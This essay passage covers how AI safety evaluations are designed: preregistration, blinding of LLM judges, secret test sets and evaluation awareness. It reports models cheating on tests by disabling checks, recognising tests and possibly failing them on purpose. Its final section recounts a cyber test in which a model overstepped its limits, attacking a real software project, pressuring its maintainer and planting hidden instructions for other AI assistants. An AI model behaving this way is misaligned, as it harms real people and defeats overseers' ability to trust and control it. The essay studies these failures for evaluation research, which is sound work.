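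A success does not always prove a capability, either. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. Models can also cheat by looking up the answers online, disabling a failing check or finding a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators therefore have to read transcripts as well as count successes.

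The International Network's permission to iterate does not extend to propensity evaluations, which are outside the document's scope.

### Publishing every path

If evaluators can try every reasonable way of running and analyzing a test, they could publish all of the results instead of promising to use only one way. Pearce similarly suggested that epidemiologists could put full tables of findings online. Lash and Vandenbroucke (2012), in *Should Preregistration of Epidemiologic Study Protocols Become Compulsory?*, supported a public registry describing the data that epidemiologists had collected. AI evaluators could go further and release every specification, log and line of code.

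A specification curve shows the results of many analyses in one plot. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a safety instruction reduces harmful answers. With three reasonable wordings of the instruction, three temperature settings, two LLM judges and two ways of treating unreadable answers, there are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 specifications. The evaluator estimates the effect under each one and plots the estimates from smallest to largest, with a grid underneath that marks the choices behind each estimate. If all 36 show a similar reduction, the result doesn't depend on these choices. If the reduction appears only with one judge, the grid makes that obvious. An evaluator who had registered a plan to use only that judge would have reported the reduction without seeing that it depended on the judge.

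Testing different combinations of settings takes much less work in AI evaluation than in medicine, where testing another dose means recruiting more patients. The same saved answers can be used to compare the two judges and the two ways of handling unreadable answers. Only the nine combinations of wording and temperature require new runs.

An evaluator can still influence the result by choosing which specifications to include. Suppose the reduction appears with judge A but not with judge B, so that half the specifications support it. Adding three slightly altered copies of judge A raises the share to four-fifths with no new evidence, and leaving out judge B raises it to 100%. The share of specifications that agree is therefore not the probability that a claim is true. The estimates also share questions and often answers, so 36 results that agree are much weaker evidence than 36 separate confirmations.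 An error common to all of them, like the bug that Gringras found only by reading raw replies, can leave the curve looking robust. Registering the list of specifications beforehand would at least stop an evaluator from adding or dropping judges after seeing the results.

Openness about published studies also doesn't reveal the results of unpublished ones. A company could run ten evaluations and release flawless logs for only the most favorable one. In *Observational Studies*, the *PLOS Medicine* editors acknowledge that no practice confined to published reports can guard against selective publication, and suggest that registration might.

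Some evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything. A model that has seen the test questions in training may score higher than it would on new ones, so the International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private. Logs from a test of weapons knowledge could contain dangerous instructions. Evaluators can still register a plan in these cases, because it can describe the method and leave out the questions. Complete logs are still worth keeping. If evaluators label each run as debugging, development or final, as the International Network advises, an auditor with access can reconstruct how they reached their results, even when the public can't.

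### A rigorous test of the wrong thing

A registered plan and 36 specifications will not help if the questions measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. NIST gives the example of claims about a model's "mathematical reasoning" that rest on its accuracy at answering math problems. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) explains why such claims go beyond what was measured. Evaluators can measure accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions directly, but mathematical reasoning is an abstract ability that they can study only through a definition and a set of indirect indicators. A claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond the measurement.

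Suppose a model refuses 99% of the harmful requests in a safety benchmark. Registration and blinding can make that figure more trustworthy, but they don't help justify concluding from it that the model is safe. Gringras's first sycophancy test was registered, but it was still mistaken.

On this view, evaluators should work on the test itself before trial procedure. The International Network asks them to define the concept precisely, say what the definition leaves out, measure its components separately and justify the tasks by their real-world relevance. It also warns that automated scoring can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily. For example, an evaluator might count refusals because it is harder to judge whether an answer would help a criminal.

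NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, also starts with defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, before running the tests and analyzing the results. The guidance is voluntary and apparently still unfinished. NIST issued an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until March 31, but the NIST center's list of announcements included no final version in early December. The center has also issued a draft on human uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for super intelligence. That draft is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

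Statistical modeling can reveal problems in a test that an average score hides. In AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the two determine the probability p of a correct answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

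An AI model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The evaluator estimates ability and difficulty from which answers were right and wrong, treating the questions as a sample from a larger set.

Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 language models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. So a claim that a model "answers expert-level questions" may mean less than it seems to.

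In another comparison, a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, so a preregistered comparison of the averages would have found no difference. One task consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models' performance varied more from question to question, and less across repeated attempts at the same question, than it did on the logic problems. Someone deploying a model might be able to identify the table problems it gets wrong and avoid them. That is harder when the model gets the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

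Still, a valid test can mislead if a developer reports only the best of ten runs, and validity research is open to the same abuse. NIST acknowledges that mixed models need more assumptions than simple averages, although evaluators can check some of them. An evaluator could fit several statistical models and report the most convenient one. After a bad result on a test of honesty, a developer may also decide that the test really measured how well the model follows formatting instructions. Sometimes that will be true, but it is easier to believe if the developer wrote down the definition before seeing the score. The International Network recommends defining the concept in advance partly because this limits the claims evaluators can make afterwards.

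The remaining disagreement is about how evaluators should use their limited time, since filling out a registration form leaves less of it for checking questions. Registration could fix many misleading evaluations if most of them result from selective reporting, but it will fix few if most of them measure the wrong thing.

### Questions that evidence could answer

Much of the dispute turns on facts that studies could establish:

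- Do registered studies reach different results from similar unregistered ones, and do researchers follow their plans? Skeptics expect private trial runs and unreported changes.
- Does a person or an LLM judge score an answer differently when they can tell which model or condition produced it? Does the tested model behave differently when it recognizes the test? Blinding is worth the trouble only if the answer to at least one of these is yes and evaluators can actually hide the information.
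- How much does a result change when an independent team repeats the evaluation, and would the first team's specification curve have predicted the change?
- Do developers disclose more of their unfavorable results when a checklist asks for them?
- Can incident reports reveal harms that tests missed, even if nobody knows how many people used the model?
- How long does a finding about one model remain true of its successors? If the answer is a few weeks, even a short delay for registration could use up much of the result's useful life.

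## Does fixing the plan in advance change the result?

Medicine has required trial registration long enough for researchers to look for its effects. In 2004, the ICMJE, a committee of medical journal editors, announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial that began enrolling patients after July 1, 2005 only if it was registered. Trials already under way had until September 13, 2005 to register. The committee wanted to end "selective awareness", in which doctors hear only about the trials that someone chose to publish.

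In *Update on Trials Registration*, the journal editors De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) listed 20 fields that a registration had to include, among them the funder, the target sample size, and the primary outcome with its time of measurement. Some drug companies had been writing "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, so the editors warned that they would treat uninformative entries as inadequate. They exempted phase 1 trials, which mainly look for toxicity and track how the body processes a drug. They also let each editor decide whether to require registration for early trials that explore the biology of a disease, because a blanket rule might slow innovation. AI researchers who want to explore without registering a plan first are asking for much the same exemption.

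US law moved in the same direction. In 1997 Congress provided for the ClinicalTrials.gov register, for trials on serious or life-threatening diseases, but in 2004 the editors still described registration as largely voluntary. In 2007 the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act extended the registration requirement to most drug and device trials after phase 1 and required results to be posted for many of them. *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, an analysis of the register's records from 2000 to 2020, found posted results for 36% of completed trials from 2007, compared with 8.7% to 24.5% for earlier years. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009) noted that most registered cancer trials remained unpublished.

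### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that registration changes results. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

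In the study, the share of trials reporting a success fell from 57% in the earlier group to 8% in the later one. Registration may have contributed by preventing teams from choosing their main measure after seeing the results. Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those teams had been free to choose their main measure afterwards, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate. This doesn't show that the earlier teams did choose afterwards. Of the 30 earlier papers, 23 named a primary outcome, but without registration, readers can't tell when the team picked it.

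Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison can't establish the cause. In their sample, the registered trials are exactly those published after 2000, so anything else that changed around then could explain the drop. They could rule out some explanations, such as tougher comparisons for the later drugs, because a similar share of trials used a placebo before 2000 (60%) and after (64%). But improvements in ordinary heart care could still explain the drop, since they leave a new treatment less room to help. So could the direct involvement of NHLBI staff in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

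Registration also came later in these trials than the comparison suggests. In Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. The Women's Health Study, for example, dates from 1991, and its results appeared in 2005. Many of these teams must have registered well after planning their trials, and some probably after enrolling patients. Registration may well account for part of the fall from 57% to 8%, but the study cannot show how much.

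### Registered outcomes still change

Registration can prevent outcome switching only if researchers stick to the outcomes they registered or disclose any changes. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked the reports of all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 against their protocols or registry entries. Of these reports, 58 (87%) contained undisclosed departures from the plan.

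The 87% overstates the problem, because one missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to count. The figures for primary outcomes are more worrying. The reports presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes correctly, and 13 trials left out at least one altogether. The reports also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them, an average of more than five per trial. CONSORT allows a team to change its outcomes if the report declares and explains the change. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted declared changes as correct, and they later declared two unplanned outcomes of their own.

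Some undeclared switches are harmless, but overall the switches don't look random. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review of 27 studies of the problem. Eight of those studies checked whether switching favored statistically significant results, and it did in half the trials.

Voluntary registration has had similar problems in neuroscience. A search reported by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, found 385 preregistered studies that record electrical activity in the brain. Of these, 92 had led to published papers, and only 15 of those papers (16%) fully followed their plans.

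So registration restrains researchers less than its name implies. But without registered plans, Goldacre's team would have had nothing to compare the reports with.

### Thirty-one ways to change an AI experiment

No comparable before-and-after record exists for AI evaluations. The main evidence so far is about how many choices evaluators have that could change a result. Vaccaro lists 31 choices in experiments on AI agents, in seven groups: the model, its scaffold, the prompt, the design, the processing of replies, the analysis and the reporting.

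Some of these choices are familiar from medicine, but others are specific to AI. A researcher can let the model write longer answers in one condition than in another, switch its memory on or off between trials, move an instruction from the middle of the prompt to the end, or resend a question whenever the reply is unusable. Each can look like routine engineering, and a paper may never mention it.

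Vaccaro argues that the problem is worse in experiments on AI agents than elsewhere because they are cheap to run and involve many choices. Experiments on people also involve many choices, but trying them all would be expensive. Standard AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and metric are fixed.

In Vaccaro's anchoring simulation, the choice of specification determined whether the result was humanlike anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. She points out that a researcher could even report consistent anchoring "across three models from different families", which sounds like a robustness check. But there are 84 ways to pick three models out of nine, so a researcher who looks at all nine first has many chances to find three that agree.

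Vaccaro proposes registering the whole set of models, prompts and settings, along with the rule for combining the results. Registering just one of the 2,430 specifications would not have settled whether language models anchor, and she doesn't claim to have settled it.

### What the template asks for

Vaccaro's template for preregistration adds fields for the choices that are specific to AI.

**Model version.** On the form, researchers give the exact identifier, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", plus the sampling settings and limits on length, time and retries. For a model reached over the internet, they also give the access date, because a provider may change a model's behavior without changing its name. For a downloadable model, they give a hash, a short code computed from the file that identifies the exact copy.

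Researchers must paste in the full text of their prompts, including any system message and worked examples. A summary isn't enough because small changes in wording or formatting can change a model's behavior.

The form asks about pilot history: how many prompts the team tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. A reader should know if the team tried fifteen prompts and registered the one that produced the expected pattern, although trying fifteen is not misconduct.

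If a language model scores the replies, the plan specifies the model's version, its prompt, and what happens when judges disagree or refuse to score.

The team must decide beforehand whether to exclude a refusal, retry the prompt, fill in a value or count the refusal as a separate category. Suppose that, in 200 replies, a model lies in 20, refuses in 60 and answers honestly in 120. The rate of lying is 10% if refusals stay in the total and 14% if the team drops them. If the team counts both lies and refusals as failures, the failure rate is 40%.

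The template also allows adaptive designs. For example, a team may plan to switch to harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%, as long as it writes the rule down before running the pilot. Finally, the researchers attest that they have not begun collecting data.

### A short registration to copy

The example below is for an invented propensity evaluation that tests whether time pressure makes a model claim to have done work it didn't do. Most of the example's fields follow Vaccaro. The rule for failed runs is based on one in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026), which adapts a standard registration form to experiments with language models.

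| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does a sentence about a deadline make the model more likely to claim work it did not do? |
| Prediction | Yes, the rate of false claims will rise. |
| Model | Full dated identifier, provider and access dates. Temperature 1, at most 8,000 tokens per run, one tool that opens files. |
| Test items | 200 office tasks. Each asks the model to check 12 files, one of which will not open. The hash of the task file is attached. |
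| Prompts | Full text attached. The two versions differ only in the sentence "The client needs this in ten minutes." |
| Pilot history | The team tried 14 deadline sentences on 10 other tasks, using this model and one other. It chose the sentence that produced the most false claims. |
| Runs | Five per task and version, 2,000 in all. Nobody looks at the scores until every run has finished. |
| Primary outcome | The share of valid runs in which the final report states or implies that the model checked all 12 files. |
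| Judge | Full identifier and prompt attached. A person also scores 50 runs that the judge flagged and 50 that it did not. If the two agree on fewer than 90, the team makes no confirmatory claim. |
| Refusals and failed runs | A refusal is a valid run without a false claim. A second analysis leaves refusals out. The team repeats a crashed run once, then drops it. If it drops more than 5% of runs, it makes no confirmatory claim. |
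| Analysis | For each task, the difference in the rate between versions, averaged over the 200 tasks. The team claims an increase if the whole 95% confidence interval is above zero. It claims equivalence if the 90% interval lies within 5 points of zero. |
| Exploratory | Every other analysis. |
| Changes | Numbered and dated, with a note of what the team had seen by then. |
| Declaration | Nobody on the team has run these 200 tasks on this model. |

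According to the pilot entry, the team picked the most effective of 14 sentences, so a large effect would show that a deadline can increase false claims, but not that a typical deadline does. A reader who saw only the final prompt would not know that the sentence had been chosen this way.

Under the plan's judge entry, a person checks equal numbers of flagged and unflagged runs, which makes agreement harder to reach by accident. If only one report in ten contains a false claim, a judge that never flagged anything would still agree with a person on about 90 of 100 randomly chosen runs.

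The analysis averages over tasks because five runs of one task tend to resemble each other. If about 10% of reports contain a false claim, the 95% interval would extend roughly 3 points either way. The study could therefore easily miss a 2-point increase, which is better to know before running it.

### How common registration is in AI safety

*Safety Under Scaffolding* calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". This is an informed impression rather than a count, but it fits the incentives, because AI research venues do not require registration, as noted in *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for making it mandatory. By contrast, *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Ertaç, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of experimental economics papers with a preregistration in 19 leading journals grew from 7 in 2017 to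 190 in 2023.

The exceptions in AI, papers that did register a plan, vary in how much their registration proves. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of papers that evaluate AI, describes its registration as time-stamped before the manuscript was posted, which could also be true of a plan written after the data were in. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) dates its plans against the start of data collection, which is more informative. An AI agent designed and ran the studies under a human author's direction, and with two stated exceptions, each study that called a model had a registered plan before the first call. The paper numbers its later changes, records what was known at the time of each, and reports that one came after the two pilot readings it governed.

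Government evaluators may be ahead of academic ones in using preregistration. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has said it preregisters. The paper also finds that existing recommendations give few details on how to preregister, and it proposes a protocol with six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions.

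Evaluators register the plan at the end of the third phase, before collecting data, either publicly or with a restricted group such as a review board. At the end of the sixth phase, they file a final report that explains every departure from the plan. The protocol is looser than Vaccaro's template in one respect, because it tells evaluators to explore the data first and adjust the analysis plan if they find unexpected patterns. At that point, the result they want can influence which analysis they choose. The final report should disclose the adjustment, but readers should still treat the adjusted analysis as exploratory.

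Carro and colleagues say the protocol suits audits and high-stakes decisions but doesn't suit very short timelines, pure exploration or established routine tests. A safety test in the last days before a release is both high-stakes and rushed, so evaluators would have to write much of the plan before the model arrives. The paper applies the protocol to five existing studies and one hypothetical case. These examples show that people can fill it in but don't test whether using it changes what evaluators report.

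### Registering after a quiet pilot

The deadline study above would cost $100 at 5 cents a run, so a team could easily try it in private before registering it. Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and his coauthors, who doubt that registration helps much when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds.

She replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because expense no longer discourages people from searching for a result. She compares this with reviews that pool published studies. Anyone can reanalyze those studies at almost no cost, and researchers now widely endorse registering such reviews. This is a good argument for restraining the search, but it doesn't show that registration can do so. Thomas and colleagues think that ordinary registration can't, because it protects a study only if the data don't exist yet, and a released model can produce the data at any time.

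The pilot field helps somewhat, because a team that ran six pilots would have to lie on the form to hide them, while in an ordinary paper it could just leave them out. That should deter people who drift into selective reporting without quite meaning to, who probably outnumber outright cheats. Outside review also adds some protection. Carro and colleagues note that if reviewers can require even small changes to a plan, a team that has secretly finished its study can no longer pass it off as the registered one.

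Stronger protection requires test items or a model that the team can't try out before registering. An independent group could write the final test items and release them only after registration, or the team could register its plan for a model that hasn't been released yet, as Thomas and colleagues propose. For outside evaluators, the model's provider could also confirm from its usage records when they first ran the test.

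### Sealed plans for dangerous tests

A public plan for testing whether a model can help build a weapon could reveal which steps are hard and which prompts might get around the model's refusals. Navaie would allow documented exceptions to preregistration for such hazards. Under his code, researchers must list what they withhold, justify withholding it, and say who can get access and when they will reconsider.

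Evaluators could still fix the plan in advance while keeping it private. They would run it through a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, and publish the string on a dated public page. Changing even a comma in the plan produces a different string, and with a modern hash function nobody can feasibly find a second document that produces the same one. Later, an auditor with clearance would hash the plan again. If the strings match, the plan has not changed since the string was published. Gringras used the same technique to protect the key to his blinded answers.

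A seal has weaknesses that an open registration doesn't have. A developer could seal ten plans with ten different predictions and later open only the one that came true. To prevent this, an outside body could issue numbered entries and require the developer to open all of them to an auditor by a set date. An outsider could also guess a short plan built from a known template by hashing every likely version until one matched. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing solves this. A seal shows when the plan existed, but not whether the team had already run the test by then.

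Developers need to seal only the tasks and prompts. The model, the general area, the number of tasks, the elicitation budget, the stopping rule and the pass threshold would give little help to an attacker. If developers could seal whatever they liked, some would probably publish plans too vague to be useful, like a trial registration that identifies the drug only as "investigational drug".

### Who compares the report with the plan

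Goldacre's team took one to seven hours to check each trial. It sent correction letters about all 58 misreported trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, although both endorsed CONSORT and belonged to the group of journals that had made registration compulsory. The *New England Journal* said that it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report.

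Some of this checking should be easier for AI evaluations. Goldacre's team had to search free text for outcomes that the report might word differently from the plan, and it knew of two outcomes it had miscoded for this reason. Evaluation logs can record the model identifier, the prompt and the number of runs. If the plan uses the same fields, a script can compare the two in seconds, as long as the evaluators hand over complete logs. A person still has to judge whether the main claim is based on the registered outcome and whether the stated reason for a change makes sense.

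Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to do this by asking authors whether they registered and asking reviewers to look for undisclosed choices. But reviewers already have little time, and *COMPare* suggests that journals can support a rule for a decade without enforcing it. Developers also publish their own model reports, which don't need a journal reviewer's approval. An outside auditor could compare a developer's report with the sealed plan, but the contract would have to let the auditor publish any discrepancies without the developer's permission.

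## Who can be blinded when the subject is a model?

A registered plan can name the judge and the scoring rule, but a judge who knows which model wrote an answer may still score it too generously. Medicine guards against this by blinding. Besides patients, outcome assessors and analysts, a trial can blind the doctors and nurses, who might otherwise give one arm extra care. Each of these groups has a counterpart in an AI evaluation:

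| In a trial | In an AI evaluation | How to blind them |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The tested model | Make the test hard to tell from ordinary use |
| Doctor or nurse | The people and software running the test | Run every model through the same code, without manual help |
| Outcome assessor | A human grader or LLM judge | Remove names and other clues from the answers |
| Analyst | Whoever computes the results | Call the conditions A and B until the analysis is finished |

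An engineer who knows which model is running might repair a broken tool for one model but not for another. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras reduced this risk by running all six models through the same code, with no model-specific handling. There is hardly any medical evidence on blinding analysts. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 47 studies of blinding and found only one with usable data on blinding analysts, and its results were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

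An AI developer has no close counterpart in a clinical trial because it can train the model on the test questions, whereas a drug company can't train patients to score well on a depression scale.

### What blinding changes in medicine

The most direct way to test whether unblinded assessors are biased is to have blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analyzed 21 trials that did this, with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed. The review compared the assessors' odds ratios, which divide the odds of a bad outcome in the treatment arm by the odds in the control arm, so a lower ratio makes the treatment look better. Unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 36% lower than those of blinded assessors (95% confidence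 interval 4% to 57%).

In the typical trial, reclassifying 3% of the patients would have removed the difference between the blinded and unblinded results. Suppose each arm has 100 patients, and blinded assessors find 30 bad outcomes with the treatment and 40 without it. The odds ratio is (30/70) / (40/60), or about 0.64. If unblinded assessors rate six of the 30 bad outcomes in the treatment arm as good, the odds ratio falls to (24/76) / (40/60), or about 0.47, even though the two sets of assessors agree on 97% of patients.

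*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) covered far more trials and found no clear average difference. The study, MetaBLIND, used 142 meta-analyses that each pooled blinded and unblinded trials, 1,153 trials in all. For subjective outcomes, odds ratios were on average 1% higher in trials with unblinded assessors than in trials with blinded assessors, with a 95% interval from 14% lower to 18% higher.

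MetaBLIND had to compare different trials with each other, which could have hidden a real bias. Pitre and colleagues point out that teams may be more likely to blind a trial when they expect bias, and that published reports often leave it unclear who was blinded. Comparing blinded and unblinded assessments of the same patients avoids both problems, but few trials allow it, and most of those in Hróbjartsson's review tested surgery or other procedures. Pitre and colleagues pooled three reviews of such comparisons, covering 83 trials, and found that unblinded assessors lowered the odds ratio by 14%. This is probably a better estimate of the bias than 36%. Moustgaard and colleagues also recommend that trials keep using blinding.

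These figures are mostly about a treatment's benefits, whereas safety tests look for harms. In *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, odds ratios for drug harms were 32% lower in trials that did not blind their participants than in trials that did. That estimate comes from only 20 meta-analyses, but it suggests that people who know what they are testing can also underestimate its harms.

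### Judges that favor their own answers

A human grader who uses one chatbot every day may recognize its phrasing, and an LLM judge may be grading answers it wrote. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than they deserve. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains that this is hard to measure, since a strong model may rank its own answers highly only because they are better.

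*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how a panel of other judges ranks the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the panel did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Judges favored answers from their own model family by about the same amount, so a developer can't avoid this bias by having one of its models grade another.

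Judges still favored their own answers when the writers' names were hidden, and showing the names reduced this bias by about 8%. The judges were apparently responding to the text itself.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists even when judges score against a rubric, a list of specific criteria. The bias was stronger for answers the judge identified as its own when asked. It also grew with answer length on medical and coding questions, perhaps because longer answers are harder to check.

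Names can strongly affect a judge's scores when the text offers no other clues to its source. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose sets of story constraints from a shared list, which left no writing style to recognize. Self-preference disappeared when the selections were unlabeled. But judges raised the scores of selections labeled as their own and lowered the scores of those labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Evaluators should therefore hide the names, which takes almost no effort, but they shouldn't assume that this makes the judge impartial.

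Using several judges helps only with biases that the judges don't share, and a panel with a shared bias could agree closely and still be wrong. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of how wordy models were correlated at 0.87 with the raw length of the replies, compared with 0.44 for human raters. The LLM judges' ratings of a model's behavior also matched the model's description of itself in a way that human ratings did not.

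### Masking the answers

An evaluator can remove names and traces of the scaffold, as Gringras did, and can also shuffle the answers and format them identically. None of these steps hides the writing style. A separate model could paraphrase every answer to disguise the style, but it might also drop a warning or blur a dangerous instruction, and then the judge would be scoring something the tested model never wrote. A simpler precaution is to choose a judge from a model family that isn't in the comparison and have people score a sample.

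The evaluator should compare the judge with those people separately for each model, because high overall agreement can hide a bias, as it did in the medical trials. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 5% of the time, and the judge agrees with people on 97% of its answers. If every disagreement is an unsafe answer that the judge called safe, the measured failure rate is 2%, less than half the true rate.

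Blinding is unnecessary when a program checks multiple-choice answers against a fixed key, because it applies the same rule to every model. But evaluators can't always switch to multiple choice to avoid using a judge. Gringras found that asking the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form changed some safety scores by up to about 20 percentage points. A fixed key also can't score a long attempt to break into a network, where the evaluator has to decide which actions were within the rules.

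### Hiding the test from the developer

An answer key also loses its value if the model has already seen the answers. This can happen by accident, since developers train models on huge collections of web pages that include public tests. A developer may also train a model on similar questions to raise its score. Evaluators can prevent much of this by keeping the questions secret.

In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to NIST (2026), outside organizations contribute unpublished datasets, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment and publishes the scores. It calls the data "blind", meaning that developers cannot see it or train on it.

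NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests. One has 641 trials of a task involved in controlling quantum dots, semiconductor structures that can confine single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials of interpreting images of genetic variants, and the third has 3,000 trials of recognizing public safety events in images. Each test has a fixed numerical measure of error, so the scoring doesn't depend on an LLM judge.

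AITE hides the data from developers, but it publishes the tasks, the measures of error, and each model's name and score. It also doesn't try to stop a model from recognizing that it is taking a test. This matters little so far because the tests measure capabilities rather than whether models lie, cheat or exceed their instructions. A model that recognized a test could still fail it on purpose.

The program is also still small. It began with results from one example model, and NIST plans to accept only a few more models and tests in the first of four phases. NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns that performance on these tasks may not carry over to others.

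Secret questions protect a test only if the developer can't learn about them indirectly. If an evaluator sends the questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer could find them in its logs. Repeated scores also reveal which versions of a model happen to do well on those questions. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 70% and its own independent errors. On 1,000 questions, the best of them will typically score almost 73% by luck alone. An evaluator can limit this effect by restricting the number of submissions or by using fresh questions for the published score.

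### A subject that can change its behavior

Patients who know which group they are in can distort a trial even if everyone else is blinded. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review in which unblinded patients exaggerated self-reported outcomes by 0.56 standard deviations. Some treatments, such as talking therapy, can't be hidden from the patient, so researchers often blind the assessor instead. In *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, 44 of 52 trials blinded the assessor.

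Blinding the judge doesn't help much if a model behaves well because it recognizes a test. The judge will correctly record good behavior that might not occur in ordinary use.

If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the effect on the results depends on what is being compared. If it recognizes the test equally often with and without a safety instruction, the difference between the two conditions may still show whether the instruction helps, though the measured rate of bad behavior may be too low in both. If a newer model recognizes tests more often than an older one, comparing them could show an improvement that isn't there.

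Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, or by asking it afterwards what it thinks the task was for. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a rising trend, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better than earlier models at recognizing tests and Mythos Preview appeared more aware of them than Opus 4.6.

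Hiding a test from a capable agent is also difficult in practice. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a closed environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. It still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating the agent and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### The July 2026 incident and its replay

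A UK AISI test that summer showed what can happen when a model wrongly decides that its surroundings are simulated. The institute was testing whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, and had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* reports that its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test's intended limits in ways that affected real people and organizations.

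In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by corrupting software the target uses. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. It also planted hidden instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

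UK AISI then replayed the incident to find out whether a mistaken belief explained the attack (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). When an AI agent's record of a task becomes too long, software replaces it with a summary and the model continues from there. The researchers made such a summary from the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated the results of the model's actions.

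When asked separately, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time, given about four clarifications, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack, or at least prepared to, in every replay, including all 25 with the full 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. A mistaken belief therefore doesn't fully explain the behavior.

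Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

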